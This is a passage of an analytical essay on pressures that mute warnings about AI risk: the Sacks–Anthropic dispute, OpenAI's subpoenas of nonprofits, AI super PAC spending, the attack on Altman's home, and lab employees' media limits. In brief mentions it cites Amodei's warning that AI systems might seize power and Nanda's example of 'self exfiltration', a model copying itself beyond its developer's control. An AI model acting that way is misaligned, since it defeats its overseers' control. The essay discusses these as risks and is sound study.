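Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. Sacks's posts were too short to explain how Anthropic was doing this, but his other remarks fill in most of the argument. The argument is that Anthropic frightens people about AI, which leads state legislators to pass laws. Each state writes its own, so AI companies face what Sacks called a "patchwork" of rules. Start-ups have less money than Anthropic to spend on complying, so some fail or never get started, and Anthropic has fewer competitors.

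The point about costs is sound in general. As a hypothetical example, if compliance cost every company $1 million a year, a start-up with annual revenue of $10 million would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, would spend about 0.014 per cent.

But the example does not fit SB 53. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said that the law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. On his account, the start-up in the example would pay nothing, while Anthropic, with revenue 14 times the threshold, would have to comply. Anthropic would have had little reason to propose exempting start-ups if it were trying to use the law to crush them.

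Amodei also argued that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This argument is less persuasive because Anthropic could profit from having many start-ups that build apps on Claude and few that train their own large models and compete with it. The exemption may not protect those competitors indefinitely, since they could outgrow it or another state could pass a similar law with a lower threshold.

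SB 53 may help Anthropic in a way Sacks didn't mention. In its September endorsement, quoted by Newsio, the company warned that without the law, competition might push labs to weaken their safety programs and disclose less. If Anthropic intended to keep its own programs anyway, a law that made OpenAI and xAI do the same would remove a disadvantage. Anthropic would gain against large competitors rather than start-ups. But a company that sincerely feared competition would weaken safety would also want the law, so the endorsement doesn't show which motive mattered more.

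The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation has the least support. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 without Anthropic's endorsement. Gizmodo found little evidence that the company was behind the states' laws and noted that after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it was "pleased" with the bill. Anthropic did spend $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. But technology companies and investors had put more than $100 million into political groups promoting AI ahead of the 2026 elections.

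Anthropic responded to the complaint about a patchwork of state laws by saying it also wanted a national standard. Clark said the company had supported California's bill only because Congress had made no progress, and he asked whether Sacks had published his own proposal for federal regulation. Clark argued that light rules now could prevent the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought had harmed the nuclear industry. A single standard would spare companies from following fifty sets of rules, but it would not satisfy someone who fears regulatory capture, because a company can shape a federal agency as well as a state law. By August 2026 Sacks was mocking a federal plan, which he attributed partly to Amodei, as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected the plan to involve testing and approving models before release, which would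 burden companies far more than publishing safety protocols.

404 Media called Clark's essay "self-serving sci-fi speculation" but said the charge would be more convincing if it did not come from Sacks and Musk, who had influenced policy by working directly for the president.

### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei replied on Tuesday 21 October in a statement on Anthropic's website. He did not name Sacks or mention Clark's essay, but he wanted to correct "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances".

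Much of the statement describes Anthropic's good relations with the government. Amodei cited a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War and the company's offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1. He recalled praising the AI Action Plan and having "a good conversation" with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. He said Anthropic had hired both Republicans and Democrats and had former Trump officials on an advisory council. He described the dispute over state laws as only a respectful disagreement with "a single proposed amendment". To answer the charge of "woke AI", he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most of its main competitors.

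The statement hardly mentions danger from AI itself. Amodei wrote that AI should bring "human progress, not peril", that there were risks Anthropic would not take, and that the stakes were very high, but he did not say what might go wrong. He left out loss of control, biological weapons and extinction, and even the job losses he had predicted in the spring. He described only one risk in detail, which was that selling advanced chips to China would threaten "American AI leadership". He ended with Vice President Vance's remark that AI would "probably" both help and hurt people, and said that this "perfectly captures our view".

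That is much milder than anything in Clark's essay, although the two texts had different purposes. Anthropic's July response to the Action Plan is a better comparison. There too, the company praised the administration and then asked for export controls and transparency, so it was already addressing the White House politely before Sacks's October post. After the post, it added the long account of its contracts, events and Republican connections, and the defence against the charge of political bias.

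Anthropic's policy positions stayed the same. Amodei again opposed the ban on state laws, defended SB 53 and asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, all of which Sacks disliked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) likewise described the company as "staying true to the positions it has held all along", but under pressure from the argument "to do damage control".

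The attack clearly caused Amodei's statement, and probably its ingratiating tone. His reason for leaving out catastrophic risk is less clear. He may have feared losing contracts, or he may simply have been answering the accusations, most of which concerned start-ups, party politics and bias. Responding to a charge of fear-mongering with a list of frightening possibilities would also have given Sacks another example. The attack had made a blunt warning both less likely to persuade this audience and more damaging to Amodei, and under the earlier decision rule either change would favour saying something milder.

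Companies that Sacks had not attacked were also careful. Newsio reported that week that the leaders of Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia had gone to White House dinners, promised large investments in the United States and softened their public positions. Any company that sells to the government or depends on its trade policy has a reason to be polite to it, so Anthropic might eventually have written something similar even if Sacks had not accused it of fear-mongering.

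### The company's later warnings

Anthropic continued to answer the political criticism for the rest of 2025. Fortune reported that in November the company announced its latest model had scored 94 per cent for political "even-handedness". In December its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, gave testimony titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* to a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra, 2025).

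If Sacks's attack frightened Amodei into silence about catastrophic risk, the silence lasted about three months. On 26 January 2026, he published an essay of about 19,000 words on his own website, naming the dangers that his October statement had left out. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he warned that AI systems might seize power, autocratic states might use them for repression, and individuals might use them to make biological weapons. Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer. He was also harsher about his opponents than in October. Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry* quotes him as writing that "it's the least responsible players who advocate most strongly against regulation".

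In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) told readers to "avoid doomerism" before he discussed the dangers of AI. He used the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and more broadly for thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He wrote that some of the "least sensible voices" had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. They had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which he said made a political backlash inevitable. By 2026, he wrote, that backlash was shaping policy, even though "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He wanted people to discuss the risks in a "sober, fact-based" way that could survive changes in political fashion.

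Amodei separated himself from doomers but still claimed that AI might cause a catastrophe. He did this partly because he thinks the most pessimistic people are wrong, and partly because he thinks their language backfired. Distancing himself for the second reason is strategic moderation, and hostile labels are part of the backlash he had in mind. But he traced the problem to 2023 and 2024, before Sacks entered the White House, so the October attack is unlikely to have given him the idea.

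Clark's essay was full of creatures, fairy tales and things coming to life in the dark, which sounds much like the language Amodei advised against three months later. Amodei did not mention Clark, and he was complaining about sensational social media accounts from years before. But an employee who read both might reasonably conclude that the chief executive preferred a calmer style.

People more worried about AI than Amodei objected to his use of the word. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi called it "clearly used as a slur or at minimum an ad hominem attack". He argued that it lowered the status of anyone much more concerned than Amodei and protected Amodei from similar attacks. He summarized the message of Amodei's essay as a warning that AI might kill everyone, but that one should be careful not to say so too plainly. If Zvi is right, the label can discourage blunt warnings even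 when it comes from a company that critics call doomers. Amodei would presumably reply that he was criticizing bad arguments. Zvi also judged Amodei's essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work", which counts against the idea that Sacks had made Amodei tone down his views.

Amodei's careful wording gave him limited protection from headlines. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns AI could 'inevitably destroy humanity'* attributed to him roughly the belief that his opening pages had called false. When a speaker moderates a warning to avoid the label, other people may restore the parts he took out.

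In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on contractual limits to military uses of its technology, and Anthropic said it would take legal action, according to Fortune (2026). The designation made quarrelling with the government much riskier. The dispute was about those limits rather than warnings of catastrophe, so it does not show that the government punished Anthropic for what it said about AI risk. But Anthropic's response shows that it was willing to oppose the administration publicly over something it cared about.

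Clark also continued to speak publicly. In a March 2026 interview for *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026), he discussed the possibility of AI causing mass unemployment. In his personal newsletter the previous October, he had given the prospect of AI systems designing their successors as one reason for his fear. Eight months later, in June 2026, Anthropic published figures on the subject under its own name. In "When AI builds itself", it said that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, and that if the trend continued, AI systems could handle tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

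## Subpoenas, political spending and blame for violence

Anthropic could answer Sacks with a long public statement, a list of government contracts and a lobbying budget. Most people who warn about AI have no such resources, and a hostile label harms them more if a penalty comes with it. OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it. Technology investors paid for advertisements against a politician who had written an AI safety law. After an attack on Sam Altman's home, people who talked about extinction faced blame for violence. Under the earlier decision rule, these penalties raise c, the harm of being labelled, so they discourage mild warnings as well as blunt ones. They also make it harder to isolate the label's effect, because someone who goes quiet after a subpoena may fear legal action and not care about the label.

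### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was restructuring as a for-profit company, and Elon Musk was suing to stop it. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that had criticized the restructuring. At least seven had received them by mid-October, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Some, such as the Future of Life Institute, work on catastrophic risk, while others, such as the San Francisco Foundation, were mainly concerned about what would happen to OpenAI's charitable assets.

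Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that worked on SB 53 and has three full-time employees. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces its nine requests. Several were about links to Musk, or to Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid for OpenAI. But one was for the name of every funder of Encode, with the amount and date of each contribution, and another was for all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said OpenAI was asking for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees while the legislature was still debating the bill.

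Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, received two subpoenas, one for himself and one for his organization. The subpoenas covered all of the organization's funding sources and everything it had on OpenAI's governance and restructuring. Johnston said this was in practice a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Some of them had talked to him in confidence for a report on OpenAI. A demand like this could therefore discourage people who were never subpoenaed from talking to a watchdog, since they would have to consider whether OpenAI might read the conversation.

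Neither man gave OpenAI all it wanted. Encode formally objected, and Calvin said the company never replied. The demands were still costly. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of that. When Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs, every insurer turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said, "and that's another way of constraining speech". Futurism reported that he blamed the refusals on news coverage of the case. If he was right, speaking publicly about the subpoena may have made it harder for him to get insurance.

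Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether its critics were working with Musk or other competitors. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He called the subpoena routine in litigation and said lawyers commonly begin by asking for "all" documents, then negotiate over what the other side will produce. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

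This explanation fits Encode better than The Midas Project, which Johnston said had no part in the case. Kwon replied that the group had "suddenly" formed and campaigned against the restructuring, which Musk also opposed. Johnston answered that it was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. The explanation also doesn't account well for the request about SB 53, which covered documents unrelated to Musk. Field also quoted a judge in the case who said in August that the court was reconsidering part of what it had allowed, "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought such demands might be appropriate between large corporations but were "really oppressive" when a company aimed them at nonprofits. He expected them to be "chilling", partly because fighting a subpoena can cost as much as obeying it.

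The subpoenas placed the same burden on recipients whatever OpenAI intended. But they did not target "doomers" as such, since none of the nine requests sent to Encode concerned extinction and some of the nonprofits worked on other issues entirely. The closest similarity between the subpoenas and the label was that both came with suspicion about funding. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told reporters that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt had accused rich effective altruists of funding the alarm about AI, whereas OpenAI suspected its competitors of funding the groups.

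### Who went quiet

Calvin delayed his public complaint about OpenAI, though he kept making the case for regulating AI. The San Francisco Standard reported in September that he had received a subpoena, but he did not publicly describe the request about SB 53 until 10 October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman that he hadn't wanted the bill to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting". This was strategic moderation, since he expected to help the bill more by waiting, although he also called those months the most stressful of his professional life.

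After Calvin posted his thread, Johnston replied with his own account, and Helen Toner criticized OpenAI's "dishonesty & intimidation tactics". This looks like the process Granovetter described, in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next to do so. Johnston wrote that the subpoena "didn't work", but that it might have if he had been less experienced or more easily intimidated.

The Future of Life Institute also kept speaking, telling Field that it remained "laser-focused" on steering AI away from "large-scale risks". That is much milder than Tegmark's remark in August about losing control within two years, but the institute was answering a question about a lawsuit, so the difference is weak evidence that it had softened its message. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the subpoenas were drawing attention away from the restructuring. Even organizations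 that refuse to be intimidated have less time for their original subject if they are busy answering lawyers and reporters.

All these people spoke under their own names, so they cannot represent anyone who was too frightened to do so. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that many nonprofit leaders would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation. This is among the most direct evidence of a chilling effect, because the leaders themselves gave fear as the reason for withholding their names.

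But TechCrunch did not say how many leaders asked for anonymity or how many it had approached. Without names, nobody can check whether the same people had spoken openly a few months earlier. People also ask reporters for anonymity in ordinary times, and there is no baseline figure for comparison. Calvin published his thread on 10 October, and four days later Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, as Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also recounts. It is therefore unclear whether the leaders who asked for anonymity feared OpenAI's lawyers or the White House.

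The leaders still got their criticism out by talking to a reporter, but in a threshold model, anonymous criticism doesn't make it much safer for the next person to speak. A nervous colleague who reads a quotation from an unnamed nonprofit leader cannot tell who took the risk or whether anything happened to that person afterwards.

The unease persisted into 2026, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI had unsettled nonprofit and foundation leaders, partly because of the subpoenas. The other reasons it gave were the close links between OpenAI's charitable arm and its business, and the lack of any rule requiring that arm to pay out a minimum share of its assets. These leaders may not have said less as a result, and some may have been more worried about grants than about lawsuits.

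### Joshua Achiam

Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, was one of the people who responded to Calvin. His team's job was to promote the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. In a post on X that Goldman quoted, he said in a personal capacity, and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that OpenAI's conduct did not look good. He said the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and that people inside a company sometimes had to point out such dangers loudly.

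Achiam was criticizing OpenAI's legal tactics, not warning about extinction, and he agreed with the company that Musk was "out to get us". His post still shows that a senior employee with a public role thought even this much criticism might end his career. Kwon said that OpenAI had told its staff they were free to disagree with the company about regulation, as they had been during the argument over SB 1047. Both statements could be accurate, because a company may permit dissent while its employees still fear that it will hurt their chances of promotion.

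Achiam kept his job at first. Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, and he became the company's "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had left by mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him among several people who had left safety and ethics work, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar.

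These events don't establish that OpenAI punished him. Months passed between the post and the reorganization, and the other departures suggest wider reasons for leaving. But an employee deciding whether to speak has to estimate p and c from a handful of cases like this one. She would see that a colleague criticized the company, lost his team within months and left within a year, and she might reasonably become more cautious even if the events were unrelated.

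### Election spending

Researchers who want safety laws need politicians willing to propose them. Since 2025, politicians who do so have had to take into account super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US federal elections. If candidates avoid the subject for fear of this spending, researchers' warnings become less likely to achieve anything, even if nobody threatens the researchers.

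Leading the Future, the largest of the industry's networks, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put its funding at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its spokesman made an accusation similar to the "doomer" label when he said the group wanted to protect consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

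Sacks championed another group, Innovation Council Action, founded by Taylor Budowich. It announced plans to spend more than $100 million and had drawn up a scorecard ranking lawmakers by how closely they followed Trump's AI agenda, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Budowich said it would "hold accountable" policymakers who did not stand with the president. A scorecard can make a label like "doomer" more dangerous, because politicians can see in advance which positions may attract money against them. It is less clear how much the group spent. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, traced the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races to Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First.

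AI safety advocates had started Public First to support candidates who wanted stricter oversight. Its political group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Sledge (2026) noted in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own. Candidates who supported AI safety could therefore expect wealthy donors to back them as well as oppose them, and critics who already thought Anthropic was buying regulation had another example.

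The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs".

Bores's defeat may not be a warning to other politicians against regulating AI, because his allies had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The attacks on Bores were also not always about AI. Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* describes an advertisement that criticized him for having worked at Palantir, a technology company that helps the government carry out deportations. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's own backers, co-founded Palantir. The super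 PAC apparently thought that Bores's work there would hurt him more among New York Democrats than his views on AI would.

In Montana, Republican candidate Al Olszewski lost his primary by 30 points after a super PAC with money from Brockman spent $877,000 on his opponent. "I got crushed," he told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026). His experience might intimidate other candidates, but the 30-point margin suggests he may have lost anyway, and he complained about money, not about feeling unable to speak.

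The industry's own message most clearly avoided AI. From the start, Leading the Future planned advertisements about subjects such as the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. A Republican consultant said it was trying to help candidates "rather than talking about their own issue all the time". By June the Los Angeles Times described the rival networks' advertisements in general as so generic that they might have been written by AI. The people behind these advertisements had plenty of money and little to fear, and they moderated their message for strategic reasons. Public First's support for safety therefore did not necessarily mean that voters saw warnings about AI.

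The industry became even more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become, though donors also have a reason to give to safe candidates, who will probably be in office to return the favour. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Hostile names were now hurting pro-industry politicians too, at least where voters disliked data centres.

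None of this shows that a candidate dropped AI safety because of the money. Some may have avoided the subject before anyone could attack them, which campaign spending records would not reveal. The clearest public example suggests otherwise, since both leading candidates in the primary where the networks spent most had campaigned for AI safety.

### Paid videos

Some safety groups spent money on online creators instead of elections. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An episode of the popular science series *SciShow* that it sponsored received 1.8 million.

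These groups changed who delivered the warning more than they changed its content. One ControlAI collaboration was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which does little to avoid sounding like a doomer. Advocates also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and creators who already made videos about using AI. A warning from a familiar science presenter may persuade people who would ignore one from an unfamiliar nonprofit. In the decision rule, paying for the presenter raises r, the chance that an audience takes the warning seriously, so the group can stay blunt. It also gives critics better grounds for saying that donors pay for the alarm, because donors did pay in these cases.

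### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, police reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier that year he had written online about death, destiny and the existential risks of AI.

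Critics then accused people who warn of extinction of inviting violence. They argued that a reader who believes executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that attacking them is self-defence. The suspect's interest in existential risk makes this argument more plausible, but it does not establish why he acted, and very many people have encountered the same warnings without attacking anyone.

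Transformer reported that people familiar with AI were quick to condemn the attack, while many outside Silicon Valley seemed delighted by it. Some of the approval may therefore have come from a general dislike of AI companies and their leaders. Within two days police also arrested two people for shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect. Scripps News has also reported arrests and threats in local disputes over data centres, which people can oppose without believing that AI will cause extinction.

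Condemning violence does not fully answer the charge, because someone can condemn an attack they helped to inspire. A better reply is that a warning may be true even if a reader uses it to justify a crime. If AI might kill everyone, people need to know that so they can demand a lawful response. The charge is stronger against particular ways of speaking, such as portraying a company's chief executive as a murderer, because a researcher can say that the company's work might cause a catastrophe without doing that.

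Blame for violence could affect researchers whom other penalties do not. A professor with tenure may not care what Sacks calls her, but she may care a great deal about whether a disturbed reader will hurt someone. In Kuran's model, integrity usually pushes people to say what they believe, but here conscience could push her to soften a warning. That would still be a chilling effect, though it would come from fear for other people rather than for herself.

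No researcher appears to have said publicly that the attack made them soften a warning. Nine days after it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that safety groups were still seeking content creators to spread their message, though the reporting may have begun before the attack.

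## What employees of AI companies tell the media

Nathan Calvin could decide for himself when to complain publicly about OpenAI, but an employee of a large AI company usually needs permission to give an interview. Her employer may also influence what the audience hears. A mild interview is therefore poor evidence either that she feels calm or that insults have frightened her.

In 2025, several employees of AI companies replied to an online post by two campaigners, who had asked safety researchers at these companies to say openly that they would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race. One of the most detailed replies came from a researcher at Google DeepMind whom other commenters called Neel. He was apparently Neel Nanda, who leads the company's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models.

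### From private view to published interview

Nanda was describing how he thinks large companies generally behave, not quoting a written DeepMind policy. He guessed that a company lets an employee speak on the record to journalists or podcasters only if it trusts her not to say something that ends up in a hostile headline. The company may not mind her holding alarming views, as long as she keeps them out of interviews she gives as an employee. If careful employees get permission and blunt ones don't, a listener can learn little from ten calm interviews with laboratory staff about what the rest of the staff think.

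A researcher who tells an interviewer there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, then spends an hour explaining how to lower it, may see only the number in print. Earlier cases make this a reasonable worry. The Daily Beast left the condition on Christiano's estimate out of its own text, and Business Today's headline attributed to Amodei roughly the belief he had rejected.

Technical language gives researchers some protection from sensational coverage. Nanda's example is saying "self exfiltration" instead of "escape the data center". Both phrases describe an AI model copying itself onto computers that its developer does not control, but a reporter would struggle to build an alarming story on "self exfiltration". Specialists still understand the technical term, though the public may not realize it is a warning. The scientists Kempner studied similarly wrote "women at risk" when they meant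 sex workers.

Nanda said that company communications departments also often require the right to edit a podcast, and the host has a reason to agree, because he will want to interview other people from the same company. Someone who studies the published version can't tell whether the researcher avoided a subject, which would be self-censorship, or the company cut it.

Nanda thought employees would find it hard to defy these constraints, because they deal with the same company again and again, and one who causes trouble will stop getting permission. Suppose a blunt remark in one interview is worth b to a researcher, that it has a chance q of ending her permission, and that she would otherwise give n more interviews worth w each. She should include the remark only if

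b > q × n × w

With invented values of 0.3 for q, 10 for n and 5 for w, the remark would have to be worth more than 15. If she plans to resign the next day, n is zero and the remark only has to be worth more than zero. People who have just left a company may therefore sound much blunter than they did a month earlier without having changed their minds or become braver.

Losing permission is much less serious than losing a job. Nanda did not expect companies to fire people for statements like the ones the campaigners wanted, partly because that might create a martyr. He could imagine a company firing someone who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things, but he wasn't certain. He thought a single offence might lead to a warning, and that if the podcast was obscure, there was a good chance nobody would notice. He also thought companies took an unauthorized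 interview much more seriously than an alarming tweet that went viral. If he is right, we would expect the same employee to be blunter on social media than in interviews, and someone could check this.

Nanda wrote that in interviews on non-technical subjects he says only true things and avoids topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He advised people to assume that anyone addressing a large public audience, especially on behalf of a large company, "will not be fully speaking their mind". He felt "kinda sad" that viewers of a recent podcast of his might draw wrong conclusions if they assumed he was being completely candid, but he thought this was worth it to do research at DeepMind and influence the company from inside. He added that only a small fraction of safety staff do media work, and that he and his colleagues could by then say a fair amount about the dangers being real.

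### Nanda and Soares

Nanda's main opponent in the discussion was apparently Nate Soares of MIRI, who has written an essay urging people worried about AI to show more courage. Soares thought policymakers were confused about whether the race to superintelligence and its dangers were real, partly because people at the labs never said the world would be better off without the race. He distinguished between saying AI carries a lot of risk and asking governments to shut down every lab, including one's own. An official can easily take a general warning about risk as a request for more safety funding. Soares said several elected officials had reacted to lab employees not making the stronger statement.

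Soares wanted something fairly modest from researchers. In an interview about technical work, they could mention in a friendly tone, almost as an aside, that the whole situation was ridiculous and that stopping would be better. If a company withdrew permission over such a remark, he thought the researcher could probably do more good elsewhere. He used the term "alignmentwashing" for the use of safety researchers to make a reckless project look responsible. He suggested that a researcher who received a warning should dispute it, so that senior managers would have to decide whether they stood by the rule.

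Nanda replied that a large company does not behave like a single person. The staff who approve interviews have the job of protecting its image, and the executives who could make an exception are extremely busy. A strict media policy is therefore weak evidence of whether the company will adopt safer techniques that its researchers recommend. He thought an internal memo could change colleagues' minds with less risk. Soares agreed that for a low-profile researcher, honest efforts inside the company were probably even better than public statements, but he wanted public reminders as well.

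Nanda and Soares also disagreed about how many employees would have to speak out to make a difference. Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for a shutdown, and he doubted that a handful would matter when Hinton had already spoken out and the companies' chief executives had not. Soares thought that 12 respected people inside one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. In Granovetter's model, either could be right, depending on how many employees would speak out once about a dozen others had.

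Nanda also said that many employees, himself included, disagree with calls for a ban. He doubted that governments would agree to a ban or enforce it competently, and he did not think that making AI safe was so hard that every other plan would fail. He asked the campaigners who had written the post to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before concluding that the labs had corrupted people. Employees who sincerely think a ban is a bad idea aren't suppressing their views when they don't call for one.

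Other replies support his account. A commenter who works on making OpenAI's models more powerful called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the chance of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades was tiny, and opposed a pause. Another commenter had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause but now considered it premature. The reason given was about timing and didn't suggest fear: an early call might use up political support that a later one would need.

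Nanda, though, gave a reason for holding back besides disagreement. He wrote that even if he agreed with the statements the campaigners wanted and made them, they would probably either go unnoticed or reduce his influence at DeepMind.

The participants sometimes disagreed about what counted as a blunt statement. An employee the others called Leo wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. One reader took this as support for stopping the race now, even if that required substantial sacrifices. Nanda thought that someone who strongly opposed any government ban could agree with all of it. Anyone measuring whether researchers had softened their language would face the same difficulty.

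### What colleagues think of blunt talk

A commenter who works on capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and thought stopping all progress in AI capabilities for a few decades would be a substantial improvement. The commenter regularly said such things inside the company and had not found that it hurt them much socially, but did not expect the same at other labs. Soares also guessed that a researcher could call for a stop and keep working at Anthropic, because "Evan", apparently Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, had done both.

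The evidence here is one first-hand account and one outsider's inference. Employees who expected to suffer for blunt comments would also have been less likely to post them. Even the commenter from Anthropic thought people at the labs were generally "a bit cagier and less blunt" than they should be.

A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, which was stronger at OpenAI. Looking back, this person could often find nothing concrete to fear. At one point, they were roughly indifferent about leaving OpenAI but still scared of angering people enough to be fired. This is closer to the conformity that Penney described than to the fear of punishment that Schauer described.

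One of the two campaigners reconstructed a conversation he said he had had with many friends in much the same form. In his version, the friend says that saying publicly that they prefer an international agreement would lose them too much "face" with colleagues and might get them fired. The dialogue is weak evidence because it is anonymized and written by one side of the argument. Still, the friend's fear of colleagues and an employer, rather than politicians, fits the research on the spiral of silence, in which the effect was strongest among people who knew one another.

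Nanda worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. He thought this had already happened to some extent, after several waves of safety staff left OpenAI and what people perceived as an attempted coup there, presumably the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. A manager can use "radical troublemaker" much as a politician uses "doomer", to dismiss someone without considering their warning. But by Nanda's account, the suspicion came from events inside the industry and would have harmed safety researchers even if Sacks had never posted about them.

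### Status in Silicon Valley

Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who studies the culture of the city's AI industry, wrote that a doomer is "the lowest-status thing a person can be" in *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, a 2025 glossary of local slang on jasmi.news. She argued that Silicon Valley's rival factions all believe in technological progress, in freeing brilliant individuals from bureaucratic control, and in markets. They see doomers as pessimists about all three who want officials to slow everything down.

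Sun wrote the glossary for fun, using the year's jokes on social media, so "lowest-status" is not a measured ranking. She narrowed the claim when Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her on 4 June 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. She said she had been thinking mainly of venture capitalists and start-ups, and that the claim was "less true at the AI labs" because many people whom others would call doomers work there. Hinton and other scientists responsible for major breakthroughs have also warned about AI's dangers, which gives technical safety work considerable status among researchers. Many technical colleagues will respect someone who does this work, though the investor Marc Andreessen might make fun of her.

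Sun, who had been holding hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the frontier labs, said it was "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers that AI had perhaps a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody. Her interviewees were a mix of friends, acquaintances and strangers, so they may not represent the labs as a whole. They may also have talked more freely off the record because of their employers' media rules rather than because they were ashamed of their views.

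Sun thought the label did the most harm by influencing what young people choose to work on. If caution looks embarrassing, someone who might have gone into safety may prefer a start-up like Mechanize, which Sun said advertises that it will replace all human labour. People who never enter the field don't give interviews about AI risk, so the label could reduce the number of warnings even if no safety researcher censors herself. Sun gave no figures for how many people it puts off.

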